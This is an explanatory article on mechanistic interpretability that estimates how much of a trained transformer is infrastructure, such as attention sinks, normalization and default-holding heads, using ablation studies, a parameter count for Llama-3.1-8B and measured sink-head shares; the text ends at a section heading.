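# How much of a trained network is infrastructure rather than computation

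## What counts as infrastructure in a trained network

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and produces a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. Most current language models use a basic design called the transformer. Training sets the values of the network's parameters, which often number more than a billion even in a small modern model. Engineers fix the layout in advance, but nobody assigns jobs to the individual parts. Any division of labour among them comes from training, and researchers have to work it out afterwards by experiment.

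Mechanistic interpretability research has found many parts of trained networks that do not seem to work anything out about the text. Some control where information goes. Some supply a fixed value when there is nothing to add, or keep the numbers in the network at a workable size, and others have no measurable effect. How much of a network these parts make up depends heavily on what one counts as infrastructure. The amount matters for how little computing power the network could run on, and for what people are looking at when they monitor or audit a model from the inside.

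### The parts of a transformer

A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the worked example further on, each vector has 4,096 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original token's vector and everything earlier layers have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, likens it to a shared memory, because one layer's output can reach another layer only through it. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

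Each layer has two halves, and only the attention half moves information between tokens. It consists of attention heads working in parallel, 32 per layer in Llama-3.1-8B. For each token, a head multiplies the residual stream by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value, which are shorter vectors. It takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of every token so far, which gives one score per token. Softmax turns the scores s₁, s₂, … into positive weights that add up to one, exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). The head averages the value vectors with these weights, and a fourth matrix, the output matrix, maps the average back into the residual stream. Queries and keys determine where a head takes information from, while the value and output matrices determine what it carries over. Because the weights must add up to one, a head cannot attend to nothing, so a head with no relevant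 information to move often puts most of its weight on an attention sink, a token (usually the first) that carries little meaning.

The other half of a layer, the MLP or feed-forward layer, consists of neurons and works on each token separately. A plain neuron, the kind in OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), has one vector of input weights and one of output weights. It takes the dot product of the input weights with the residual stream and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function that is close to zero for most negative inputs. It then scales its output vector by the function's value and adds it to the residual stream. Many newer models use gated neurons, which have a third vector of gate weights. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes SwiGLU, the variety in Llama models. A SwiGLU neuron computes one number from its gate weights and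 another from its linear input weights, passes only the gate number through the nonlinear function, and multiplies the two. When the gate number is strongly negative, the product is close to zero and the neuron adds almost nothing.

A normalization layer before each half rescales the vector to a standard size. Llama uses RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant, the gain. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean and adds a learned offset. Both change only the copy of the vector that the heads or neurons receive, so the residual stream keeps its original size.

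### Infrastructure, idle parts and spares

Infrastructure here means the parts of a trained network that do the same supporting work whatever the task: they route information, hold a default or control scale. Task computation is work that depends on the input and changes what the model predicts for a particular task, such as working out which of two people in a sentence received an apple.

A part is idle if it has no measurable effect on the output for the inputs tested. The label depends on those inputs, so a neuron that responded only to Finnish legal prose would look idle on any amount of English.

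Redundant parts are different, because they do real work that another part also does or could take over. In the standard example, GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". A few attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the end of the sentence. If researchers disable a name mover, backup heads in later layers change their behaviour and make up for much of the loss. Nanda notes that the backups tend to do the job weakly even when the name mover is intact. Someone who disabled the name mover and looked only at the final answer might conclude that it did nothing.

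Whether a component is infrastructure is a separate question from whether it can be removed. A normalization layer is infrastructure and stores no facts about any particular subject, but it is hard to remove because training has fitted every later matrix to vectors of the size it outputs. A neuron that helps with one obscure fact does only task computation, yet deleting it would hardly change the model's average performance.

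The size of the damage from switching off part of a network measures how vital that part is, but damage spread across unrelated tasks is a better hint that the part is infrastructure. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) switched off five to ten attention heads at a time in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to reason step by step. Switching off heads they had linked to mathematical reasoning lowered the score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, from 30.0 to 26.6. Switching off heads they had identified using TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, lowered the scores on all four of their benchmarks to zero, even though none of the four was a trivia quiz. These heads therefore look more like supporting parts than stores of trivia. In the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, however, switching off the trivia heads did little damage, and the AIME score rose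 from 40 to 50. Neither result necessarily holds for other models.

A part can also change category from one token to the next. An attention head may leave the residual stream almost unchanged on most tokens and do task computation on the remaining few. Labels such as "idle head" therefore describe a head's average behavior over some body of text.

### How experiments sort the parts

The easiest test is to run the model on a large sample of text and record where the attention heads attend, how often each neuron activates and how large each part's output is. These measurements do not show whether anything downstream depends on the activity, because a large output may be cancelled by another, and a small one may change the result when two options are nearly tied.

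Ablation tests for dependence by interfering with the network. In zero-ablation, researchers set a part's output to zero and measure how much worse the model does. In mean-ablation they put in the part's average output instead. Park and colleagues set out the difference in a formula. Write a(x) for the vector that a head adds to the residual stream on input x, and split it into its average over many inputs and the deviation from that average:

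a(x) = μ + δ(x)

Zero-ablation removes both μ and the input-dependent term δ(x), while mean-ablation removes only δ(x). Comparing their effects therefore gives a rough way to sort the network's parts.

| Zero-ablation | Mean-ablation | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| No harm | No harm | The part is idle on these inputs, or another part backs it up |
| Harm | No harm | The contribution is constant, and the rest of the network relies on it |
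| Harm | Harm | The output varies with the input, and the variation matters |

Nanda's made-up example of the middle row is an activation that always lies between 100 and 102. It works as a fixed offset and conveys almost nothing about the text. Setting it to zero may break the model on every task, but setting it to 101 would change very little.

*Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) studied a small transformer trained on number sequences in which each term is a fixed linear function of the one before, plus a constant. Replacing the outputs of all first-layer heads with their means over 1,000 samples raised the mean squared error from 0.0001 to 0.0002. This supports the paper's conclusion that those outputs hardly depend on the input, but not its inference that the heads are therefore comparatively less useful. The rest of the network might depend heavily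 on the constant part of those outputs, and only zeroing the heads would show whether it does.

A hobbyist's LessWrong post, *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this 1*, describes a sharper disagreement in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. It measures an internal signal that responds to repeated phrases. Zeroing one head cut the signal by 57%, and the hobbyist had half drafted an explanation of how that head drives it. Mean-ablating the same head raised the signal by 7%. The result covers only one layer of one model, but it shows how a part with a steady output can be mistaken for the source of a specific computation if it is only tested by zeroing.

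In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama looked at the individual entries of the averaged value vectors inside heads. Most entries scatter around zero, so their mean is close to zero, while a minority center on some other value. When the researchers replaced a random half of these entries in Mistral 7B, next-token accuracy fell from 60.1% to 48.0% with zeros, 49.7% with means, and 51.3% with each entry's most common value. For most of what attention computes, the choice between zero and the mean therefore makes little difference. However, an average over a random half would hide a few heads where the choice matters a lot.

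The most common value can be a better replacement than the mean because a part may output the same value on most tokens. If a head adds nothing on 99 tokens out of 100 and a large vector on the hundredth, its mean is a small vector that it never produces, and mean-ablation adds that vector on every token. Zero would be more faithful on most tokens. So there is a possible fourth outcome, in which replacing the part with its mean does harm and replacing it with zero does not. This would be more a sign that the mean is a poor replacement than evidence about the part.

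Every replacement has some version of this problem. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a given part. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways a replacement can hurt performance. Deletion removes information about the input that later parts needed, and only this effect measures the part's importance. Spoofing inserts false information, so that later parts treat the input as a different one, or as something unlike anything in training.

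Li and Janson minimize spoofing by searching for the constant that does the least harm. No replacement that ignores the input can do less harm on average, because a random replacement's expected harm is an average over constants, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small, the best constant for the median head or MLP layer did 11.1% of the harm that zero did and 33.0% of the harm that the mean did. So about two thirds of the typical harm under mean-ablation came from a badly chosen constant rather than missing information. The bottom row of the table will therefore contain too many parts, and a better constant would move some of them up a row. These figures cover only one task in an old, small model.

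The mean also depends on which inputs are averaged. Park and colleagues tried mean-ablation on their reasoning model and found that it barely distinguished between groups of heads. Ablating five heads linked to reasoning lowered the score on AMC, another mathematics contest, from about 60 to about 50, and so did ablating five linked to the base model. Their prompts varied so much in length, content and stage of reasoning that no average represented them well. They zeroed the heads instead, and treated the results only as evidence of what happens when a group of heads is removed completely.

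Claims that a small set of parts is enough for some behaviour are even more fragile, because researchers test them by replacing everything else, which multiplies the effect of the replacement. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tested whether the parts that its method had identified behind a prediction were necessary and whether they were sufficient. Replacing those parts gave a necessity score of 81% with zeros, 74% with means and 75% with values from other inputs. Keeping only those parts gave a sufficiency score of 33% with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with values from other inputs. Zeroing inflates the sufficiency score because it also removes the parts that were working against the prediction.

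For the top row of the table, ablating parts one at a time cannot distinguish an idle part from one that has a backup. Researchers have to remove several parts together and check whether the joint damage exceeds the sum of the separate damages. Models trained with dropout, which zeroes random activations during training, need extra care because training has already made them robust to ablation.

Some of the input-dependent work in the bottom row is not task computation. For example, a head that always copies information from the previous token adds something different at each position, so both ablations will do harm, but it does the same routing whatever the text is about. Parts that adjust scale to the size of the incoming vector behave the same way. Separating these parts from task computation requires comparing the damage across many unrelated tasks, as with the trivia heads.

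Retraining means changing the design and training a new model from scratch. If engineers give attention heads an explicit way to do nothing, and attention sinks disappear while performance holds up, then the sinks were making up for the lack of that option in the old design. Ablation cannot show this, because the rest of a finished network has already adapted to the part being removed. Retraining takes far more compute than ablation, so most such comparisons use fairly small models.

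### A count from the blueprint of Llama-3.1-8B

Without running experiments, one could try to assign each type of matrix a role based on its place in the design and add up the parameters. Llama-3.1-8B suits this exercise because Meta has published its dimensions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 32 layers, a residual stream of 4,096 entries, 14,336 neurons per layer, and 32 attention heads per layer that share 8 sets of keys and values, four heads to a set. The vocabulary has 128,256 tokens. Every layer has four attention matrices (query, key, value, and output) and three MLP matrices: gate, up (the linear input weights), and down (the output weights). This is the usual Llama-style arrangement, which *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) also uses for its test models.

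In each layer, the query matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 parameters, about 16.8 million. The key matrix has 4,096 × 1,024, about 4.2 million, because there are only 8 sets of keys with 128 entries each. Over 32 layers, the two total 671 million parameters. The same arithmetic for the other matrices gives the following table.

| Group | Parameters | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key matrices | 671,088,640 | 8.4% |
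| Value and output matrices | 671,088,640 | 8.4% |
| MLP gate matrices | 1,879,048,192 | 23.4% |
| MLP up and down matrices | 3,758,096,384 | 46.8% |
| Token vectors and final scoring matrix | 1,050,673,152 | 13.1% |
| Normalization gains | 266,240 | 0.0033% |
| Whole model | 8,030,261,248 | 100% |

The parameter total matches the 8B given in Meta's model card, *Llama 3.1 8B*. On a narrow reading, the queries and keys handle routing, and the normalization gains control scale. Infrastructure then makes up 8.4% of the model's parameters, almost all of it routing.

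But a gate also controls whether a signal passes. *SGA-Sparse* (2026) computes the gate values first, uses them to select neurons, and skips the remaining work for the others. Counting the gate matrices as routing on these grounds raises the same model's share to 31.8%, nearly four times the narrow figure, through a change of definition alone. The choice is hard to settle from the design because *SGA-Sparse* can also compute the up values first and use those to select the neurons. Counting both the gate and up matrices as routing would bring the share to 55%.

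Other ways of dividing infrastructure from computation are just as defensible. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) proves that a standard transformer block can carry out a certain kind of rule if attention fetches the neighbouring values and the MLP applies the rule to them. The proof doesn't show that trained models work this way, only that the design allows it. If we adopt this split anyway and count all four attention matrices as routing, the share is 16.7%.

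A deeper objection, which also applies to the narrow figure, is that a matrix's type doesn't determine whether it is infrastructure. According to Nanda, the hard part of the Mary-and-John task is working out where the name movers should attend, and the copying that follows is simple. The name movers' query and key matrices help choose that position, so they take part in the task computation, but every count above treats them as infrastructure. A head that holds a default also needs its value and output matrices to do so, and counts limited to queries and keys leave them out. The architecture shows how much capacity the designers gave to choosing sources of information, but which of those choices serve every task and which solve a particular one depends on the matrices' trained values.

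### A share of what

Even with a settled definition, the percentage of a network that counts as infrastructure depends on the denominator, and the literature uses several. The most common is the number of parts. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, 458,752 neurons and 65 normalization layers. Counting a quarter of the key and value weights it shares with three other heads, a head has about 1.3 million parameters, roughly 107 times as many as a neuron's 12,288. If half of all heads were infrastructure, they would make up 50% of the heads, 8.4% of the parameters and about 0.1% of the heads and neurons combined.

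Parameter count is a fairer common measure, but it misses operations that have no parameters, such as softmax and the division inside a normalization layer, where only the gains are learned. Counting arithmetic operations also understates these steps. *LENS* (2026) observes that LayerNorm and softmax account for only a small fraction of the computation when a transformer runs, but that designers of specialised chips may still have to devote a lot of hardware to them to keep them from slowing everything else down.

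A third option is to count the parts that are active on a given token. The idle share is then always at least as large as it is over a whole body of text, because it includes every part that is idle throughout the text, plus any that are active only on other tokens. For example, nine in ten neurons may add almost nothing on a typical token, even if every neuron is active somewhere in the text.

The last denominator is loss, the penalty for giving the actual next token too low a probability. Measuring a part by how much the loss rises without it comes closest to what most people mean by importance, but the resulting shares don't add up to 100%. When parts back each other up, the increases in loss from removing them one at a time sum to less than the increase from removing them together. The shares can also sum to far more than 100%, because removing any one of several indispensable parts ruins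 the model. Averaging the loss over ordinary text also gives little weight to rarely needed abilities, so a part that matters only for an unusual task can look idle by this measure too.

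## Theory: why attention and normalization need a default

A transformer has no built-in way for an attention head to do nothing. If a head is useful on some tokens and irrelevant on others, training has to build a default from existing components. This default is usually an attention sink with a small value vector, often on a token with a few very large entries in the residual stream. The arithmetic of softmax and normalization layers explains much of why the default takes this form.

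### Why a head needs somewhere to put its attention

A head's softmax weights add up to one, however low its scores are. Subtracting the same number c from every score multiplies the numerator and denominator of exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) by exp(−c), so the weights stay the same. If all the scores are equal, the head writes the average of all the value vectors so far into the residual stream.

Training could shrink a head's value or output matrix to zero, but the head would then output nothing on every token. A head that is useful only on some tokens needs to output almost nothing by default and still contribute on those tokens. For the default, either the value vectors cancel out, which is hard to arrange because they change with the text, or the head attends to a token whose value vector is close to zero. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than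 200 studies, describes the constraint that attention weights sum to one as a widely discussed explanation for sinks.

Suppose the sink has a score of 8 and 100 other tokens each have a score of 0. Since exp(8) is about 2,981 and exp(0) is 1, the sink gets 2,981 / 3,081 of the weight, or about 97%. If its value vector is zero and no other value vector is longer than 1, the length of the head's output is at most about 0.03.

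With 10,000 other tokens, the same sink gets only 2,981 / 12,981, or about 23%, of the attention, and the output could be as long as 0.77. To get back to 97%, the sink's score would have to rise by ln 100, about 4.6, to 12.6, so longer contexts need stronger sinks. The output reaches 0.77 only in the worst case, when all the other value vectors point the same way. If they pointed in unrelated directions, they would mostly cancel, leaving an output of about 0.01. Real value vectors probably fall in between.

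### How small the sink's value has to be

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, derive a limit on the sink's value vector when a head performs a no-op. Suppose the sink gets at least 1 − ε of the attention, the head's output is no longer than δ, and no other token's value vector is longer than V. Then the length of the sink's value vector v satisfies

‖v‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

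The output is the sink's value times its weight, plus the contribution of the other tokens. That contribution can't be longer than εV, because those tokens share at most ε of the weight. For the total to stay within δ, the sink's part can't be longer than δ + εV. Dividing by the sink's minimum weight, 1 − ε, gives the bound.

In the example with 100 other tokens, ε is about 0.032 and V is 1. For the output to be no longer than 0.01, the sink's value can be at most about 0.044 long. With 10,000 other tokens, ε is 0.77 and the limit rises to 3.4, more than three times the length of any other value vector. A strong sink's value therefore has to be small, because there is almost no room for cancellation, but the bound barely constrains the value of a weak sink, whose output could be small through cancellation.

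### A task that cannot be done without a sink

The bound describes no-ops that use a sink, but it doesn't show that a head has to use one. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that a sink is necessary for one simple task. Each sequence starts with a fixed marker token and contains one trigger token at a random position. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens after the marker, up to and including the trigger, and at every other position it must output zero.

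The proof covers attention-only models. In a one-layer model, as the worst-case error approaches zero, the attention on the marker must approach 100% at every position except the trigger. If substantial attention went to ordinary tokens instead, their value vectors would have to be close to zero, because their contents are random and can't cancel out in every sequence. The head would then have nothing to average at the trigger.

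This argument depends on softmax. ReLU attention replaces the exponential with a function that turns negative scores into zero, and it doesn't force the weights to add up to one. Ran-Milo constructed a ReLU model that solves the task perfectly with no attention on the marker. Training produced the same difference. On 16-token sequences, one-layer softmax models put nearly all their attention on the marker at non-trigger positions, while ReLU models put almost none there. The proof also extends to other kinds of attention, as long as the weights always add up to at least some fixed positive amount and adding a token never raises another token's weight.

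For deeper models, the result guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. It also concerns heads that contribute on some inputs but not others. A head that never contributes could have a value matrix of zeros and spread its attention anywhere, so the absence of a sink doesn't prove that a head contributes.

### Telling a no-op from a broadcast

Many tokens can also attend to one token because it supplies them with information. Fesser and colleagues trained small models on one task for each possibility, so they knew which computation each model had to perform.

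In the first task, conditional damping, each sequence has 32 tokens, each a list of 64 random numbers. A single attention head must output zero for tokens on one side of a fixed direction and copy all other tokens. In every run, training produced a sink with a value close to zero. The sink formed fastest when about half of the tokens required zero output, but it also formed when only a tenth did, and when the head had to shrink its output on those tokens instead of removing it.

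In a close variant of this task, tokens that needed no update gave the sink 99.29% of their attention, while the rest gave it 1.22%. The sink's value had an average length of 0.063, compared with 7.872 for ordinary values. With these averages, the bound allows an output of exactly zero only if the sink's value has a length of at most about 0.056, so the trained head came close to a perfect no-op.

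Fesser and colleagues then changed the sink's value without changing the attention weights. Setting the value to zero left the mean squared error at 0.019. Replacing it with an ordinary token's value raised the error to 0.50, so attention to the sink could produce a large update and was harmless only because the sink's value was so small. Blocking attention to the sink raised the error to 0.14, because the head then had to average ordinary tokens' values.

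In the second task, global broadcast, a two-layer transformer must find the token that points furthest along a fixed direction, rotate its vector, and add the result to every token in the sequence. Here too most of the attention goes to one token, but that token's value vector is about as long as the others. Every token receives the same vector multiplied by its own attention weight, so the head's updates form a matrix of rank one or close to it.

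| | No-op sink | Broadcast sink |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pattern | Many tokens attend mostly to one token | Many tokens attend mostly to one token |
| Length of the sink's value | 0.063, against 7.872 for ordinary tokens | About 5.5, similar to ordinary tokens |
| What the head adds | Almost nothing | Nearly the same vector for every token |
| Error after zeroing the sink's value | Stays at 0.019 | Rises from 0.05 to 3.07 (second layer) |

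An attention map alone can't distinguish between the two columns. A count that treats sinks as idle heads without checking the values may include heads that supply something to the whole sequence.

Whether a broadcast is infrastructure depends on whether the vector the sink broadcasts changes with the input. In the toy task it does. When Fesser and colleagues replaced the sink's value in the second layer with one from another sequence, the output moved almost exactly towards the other sequence's answer (the cosine similarity was 0.94, where 1 means the same direction). The same swap in the first layer had little effect, although zeroing the first layer's sink did even more damage than zeroing the second's. In pretrained vision models, the broadcast sinks largely send the same vector whatever the input, and such a vector is a default.

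### How training makes a head part-time

In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) tracked how such a default forms during training. Their task, Bigram-Backcopy, uses sequences of characters from a vocabulary of 64. After most characters, the next one is sampled according to how often each character follows the current one in Shakespeare. The exceptions are three trigger characters, "t", "e" and the space. The character after a trigger copies the one before the trigger, so "ht" is followed by "h".

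An MLP can handle the first rule, which requires only the current character, but the second requires information from an earlier position, which only attention can fetch. A one-layer transformer with a single head learned to divide the task this way. The head attended to the previous character on triggers and to the start token, whose value was small, on all other characters. Zeroing the head ruined the copying but didn't affect the other predictions. Guo and colleagues call the head active on triggers and dormant elsewhere.

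In this account, two effects reinforce each other to produce the sink. On a non-trigger character, the MLP already makes the right prediction, so anything the head adds from ordinary characters makes the prediction worse. If the start token's value is small, moving attention there reduces this harm. Once most of the attention is there, whatever remains of the start token's value affects nearly every prediction, so training shrinks it further, which makes attending to the start token even less harmful.

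For a simplified version of the model, they proved what each effect does when the other quantity is held fixed:

- If the start token's value is the same for every possible next character, its attention score grows like half the logarithm of training time. A hundred times more training adds about 2.3 to the score, which multiplies exp(s) by ten.
- If its attention score is large, its value shrinks towards a vector whose entries are all equal. With 64 characters and a random start, that vector is about an eighth as long as the original. Equal entries raise the scores of all possible next characters by the same amount, so they leave the prediction unchanged.

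In the trained transformer, the errors on both rules were almost zero after 1,000 steps, but the sink's score kept rising and its value kept shrinking long afterwards. A strong sink therefore doesn't mean that the model is still learning the task.

The simplified model also has perfect solutions with a weak sink, in which the start token's value cancels the contribution of the other characters. The cancellation depends on the model's assumption that every context contains the same mix of characters. In real text the mix varies, so a fixed value can't cancel every mix. Ran-Milo's proof rules out cancellation for the same reason.

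When Guo and colleagues used ReLU attention instead, the model learned both rules within about 200 steps and never developed a sink.

### How a massive activation becomes a stored bias

The first token in a large model can be any word, but its value vector has to be reliable regardless. Massive activations are one way to achieve this. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found entries in LLaMA2-7B's residual stream roughly 10,000 times the median size. They always appeared in the same two positions of the vector, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break.

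RMSNorm divides a vector by its root mean square, so one very large entry shrinks all the others. Suppose a vector has 4,096 entries, one equal to 1,000 and the rest equal to 1 or −1. The mean of the squares is (1,000,000 + 4,095) / 4,096, about 245, and its square root is about 15.7. Dividing by this turns the large entry into 63.9 and the others into 0.064 or −0.064. If the large entry had also been 1 or −1, the root mean square would have been 1 and the division would have left the vector unchanged.

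Everything specific to the word is in the 4,095 small entries, which are now about a sixteenth of their normal size. Two tokens with the same massive entry therefore give the next layer almost identical vectors, even if all their other entries have opposite signs. The cosine similarity of those vectors is 0.992, whereas it would be close to −1 without the massive entry.

The head then multiplies the normalized vector by its key and value matrices. Each product is a sum of the matrix's columns weighted by the vector's entries, so one column has weight 63.9 and each of the others has weight 0.064. If the columns are about equally long and point in unrelated directions, the first column's contribution is roughly 16 times as long as the sum of the others. The token's key and value are therefore close to fixed multiples of one column in each matrix. The key column determines how much attention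 the token receives, and the value column determines what it passes to the tokens that attend to it.

Such a token works like a bias, a constant that a layer adds regardless of its input. Attending to the token adds a fixed vector, or almost nothing in a head whose value column is close to zero. Sun, Chen and colleagues saw such a vector in LLaMA2-7B with the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." They split the attention output into the part from the sink tokens, "Summer" and the first full stop, and the part from everything else. The sinks' part was nearly the same at every position and looked very similar for other texts. Mean-ablation leaves this kind of constant contribution in place.

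*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces where the large entries come from in Llama and Qwen models. The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention layers apply the same linear transformation to it in every text. This moves almost any first word towards the same direction. Early layers treat full stops and line breaks similarly because these tokens attend mostly to themselves there.

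One or two early MLP layers respond very strongly to that direction. In Llama 2 7B, some of their neurons have gate weights and linear input weights that point almost the same way. Since a SwiGLU neuron multiplies the gate output by the linear output, its output grows with roughly the square of the input's alignment, and large output weights amplify it further. The residual stream carries this large value forward because each layer only adds to the stream. Near the end of the network, one or a few blocks cancel the massive activation before the final prediction by adding values of about the same size and opposite sign.

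Once a massive activation is large enough, increasing it further has little effect after normalization. Raising the entry from 1,000 to 2,000 moves its normalized value only from 63.9 to 64.0, and that value can never exceed 64, the square root of 4,096. This is consistent with results from Sun, Canziani and colleagues, who trained 7-billion-parameter models with and without weight decay, a standard method for keeping weights small. Without weight decay, the largest activations were about three times as large, but sinks were less common.

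They also found that sinks don't require massive activations. When they added a second normalization step after each attention or MLP block, the largest activations shrank about sevenfold, but sinks remained nearly as common. Massive activations are therefore one way to produce a fixed key and value under the standard design, and models can learn other ways.

### Do sinks keep tokens from blending together?

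In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) offer a rival explanation based on the whole network rather than a single head. They argue that sinks are useful because they slow what they call over-mixing. Attention averages information from different tokens, and repeating this over many layers tends to make their vectors alike.

They measure mixing by how far a small change in token i's starting vector can change token j's vector after L layers. Their upper limit is

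C^L × (sum over all paths from i to j of the product of the attention weights along the path)

where C is the most that any layer can stretch a change. Suppose a path makes three hops between tokens and the attention weight is 0.1 at each. It contributes 0.001 to the sum. If a sink takes nine tenths of that attention, each weight falls to 0.01 and the path contributes only 0.000001. The sum has more paths in larger models and longer contexts, so Barbero and colleagues expect stronger sinks in both.

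Barbero and colleagues' evidence is mixed. When they removed the special start token from Gemma 7B's input, and with it the sink, replacing one word, such as "greatest" with "best", changed the other tokens' vectors much more. But removing the token may have increased this sensitivity simply by breaking the model. In small models they trained with a start token always in place, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

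The predictions about model size and context length did better at first. Strong sinks are more common in the largest Llama 3.1 model than in the smallest. Among models with about 120 million parameters, those trained on contexts of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, and training on longer contexts produced many more.

The larger training runs by Sun, Canziani and colleagues complicate the idea that long contexts are the main reason for sinks, because the models trained only on long-context predictions had the fewest. Sinks appeared in 42% of heads with a maximum context of 256 tokens, and in 46% with either 1,024 or 4,096. When they trained only on predictions made after at least 1,024 tokens of context, the share fell to 13%, and with at least 2,048 tokens it fell to about 1%.

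Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when nearby text is enough for the prediction. The drop may also occur because the average of a thousand or more value vectors varies little, so spreading attention widely already gives a steady default. Both explanations are compatible with the near-absence of sinks at 128 tokens, a shorter context than any in the larger runs.

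The no-op and over-mixing accounts are partly compatible, since a head that adds nothing to a token's representation also mixes in no information from other tokens. Barbero and colleagues themselves describe a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token, whose value vector has the smallest norm in their example.

Two observations favour the no-op account as the more basic one. First, sinks appear in one-layer models, where repeated mixing can't happen. Second, the need to output nothing explains why so many sink values are small, whereas preventing over-mixing doesn't require small values. Fesser and colleagues prove that adding the same vector to every token leaves the differences between tokens unchanged, so a sink with a large, constant value would preserve them too. The need to prevent over-mixing may still help explain why large networks leave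 so many heads dormant at once.

### From toy models to large ones

Some of the toy model's predictions hold in real models. In Llama 2 7B, Guo and colleagues found a head that is active on computer code and dormant on Wikipedia text. Zeroing its output hurt predictions on code but made little difference on Wikipedia. They also compared saved versions of OLMo-7B from different stages of training. In one of the later layers, attention to the sink tokens rose quickly and then stayed above 90%, and the sinks' value vectors became much smaller than those of other tokens. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the sink's score grew with the logarithm of training time, as it does in the toy model.

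A toy model can also be too small to show an effect. On Bigram-Backcopy, models with one or two layers had no massive activations, and models with three did. The massive activations also depended on the training algorithm. With Adam, a standard choice for language models, the start token's vector kept growing, but with plain stochastic gradient descent it stayed at a normal size while the sinks remained. Someone who studied only one-layer models would have concluded that sinks and massive activations are unrelated.

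The toy tasks also separate tokens that need the head from tokens that don't, and the experimenters know which are which. Language may not have such a clear division. In a large model, a head that looks dormant may add something small and useful, and Fesser and colleagues note that real broadcasts may be spread over several layers or involve more than one shared vector.

The proofs also don't predict how many heads will have sinks. In a model with four layers of four heads that Ran-Milo trained on the trigger task, some heads developed strong sinks, but one head in the last layer gave the start token almost no attention. A single sink at a single position satisfies the theorem for deep models, so we have to measure trained models to find what share of heads use a default most of the time.

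## Observation: counting heads and neurons in trained models

In trained large language models, most attention heads have a sink, and a small share of the neurons accounts for most of the activity on any one token. The measured percentages depend heavily on the cut-off, the text and the model.

### How many heads have a sink

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, gave every head a sink score. Write A(i, 1) for the share of its attention that token i gives to the first token. In a sequence of T tokens, the head's score is the average of these shares:

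α = (1/T) × Σᵢ A(i, 1)

A head counts as having a sink if its score is above 0.3. The researchers ran each model on 100 sequences of 64 tokens and reported the percentage of heads with a sink.

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

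On ordinary text, all but about ten of the 1,024 heads in LLaMA3-8B passed. Gu and colleagues tried 17 kinds of text, and the subject matter made almost no difference. Instruction tuning had little effect on the share of heads that passed in the Llama models, but it lowered Mistral's share from 97.5% to 88.3%.

A head can pass this test and still do a lot of computation. Suppose a head gives the first token 97% of its attention on a third of the tokens and none on the rest. Its score is about 0.32, so it counts as having a sink even though it attends to other tokens on two thirds of the text. The threshold does exclude heads that spread their attention evenly. Such a head gives the first token 1/i of its attention at position i, which averages only 0.074 over 64 tokens.

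Gu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the threshold. They compared values from 0.2 to 0.5 and found that the share of sink heads tends to fall as sequences get longer, especially with a high threshold. They chose 0.3 because it was fairly strict without being too sensitive to length. The 99% figure therefore applies to short sequences at a threshold of 0.3, and a higher threshold on longer sequences would give a lower figure.

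The zeros in the last column show a different weakness of the score. Gu and colleagues prove that with some position encodings, including the one Llama and Mistral use, every copy of a repeated token has the same vector in the residual stream. All the copies then have the massive activation that normally distinguishes the first token, and attention spreads over all of them. GPT-2 keeps its sinks, probably because it adds a different learned vector at each position, which makes the copies distinguishable.

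But identical tokens also have identical value vectors, and the average of identical vectors is that same vector. The head's output is therefore the same as if it gave the first token all its attention. The sink count drops to zero even though the head still adds almost nothing.

How a model is trained also changes the count. Gu and colleagues trained their own small models, with about 60 million parameters excluding the token vectors, on 5 billion tokens. Only 18% of the heads in their standard version had a sink. Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the share to 41%, while the loss on new text rose only from 3.73 to 3.80. At a weight decay of 5, the model learned poorly and the sinks disappeared. Two models that predict text about equally well can have very different numbers of sink heads, so the count doesn't measure how many heads need to stay quiet for language modelling.

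A high score could come from either a no-op or a broadcast. In LLaMA3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than the average for other tokens, as one would expect if most of the sinks are no-ops. Averaging could still hide a minority of heads that broadcast something.

### Neurons that never fire

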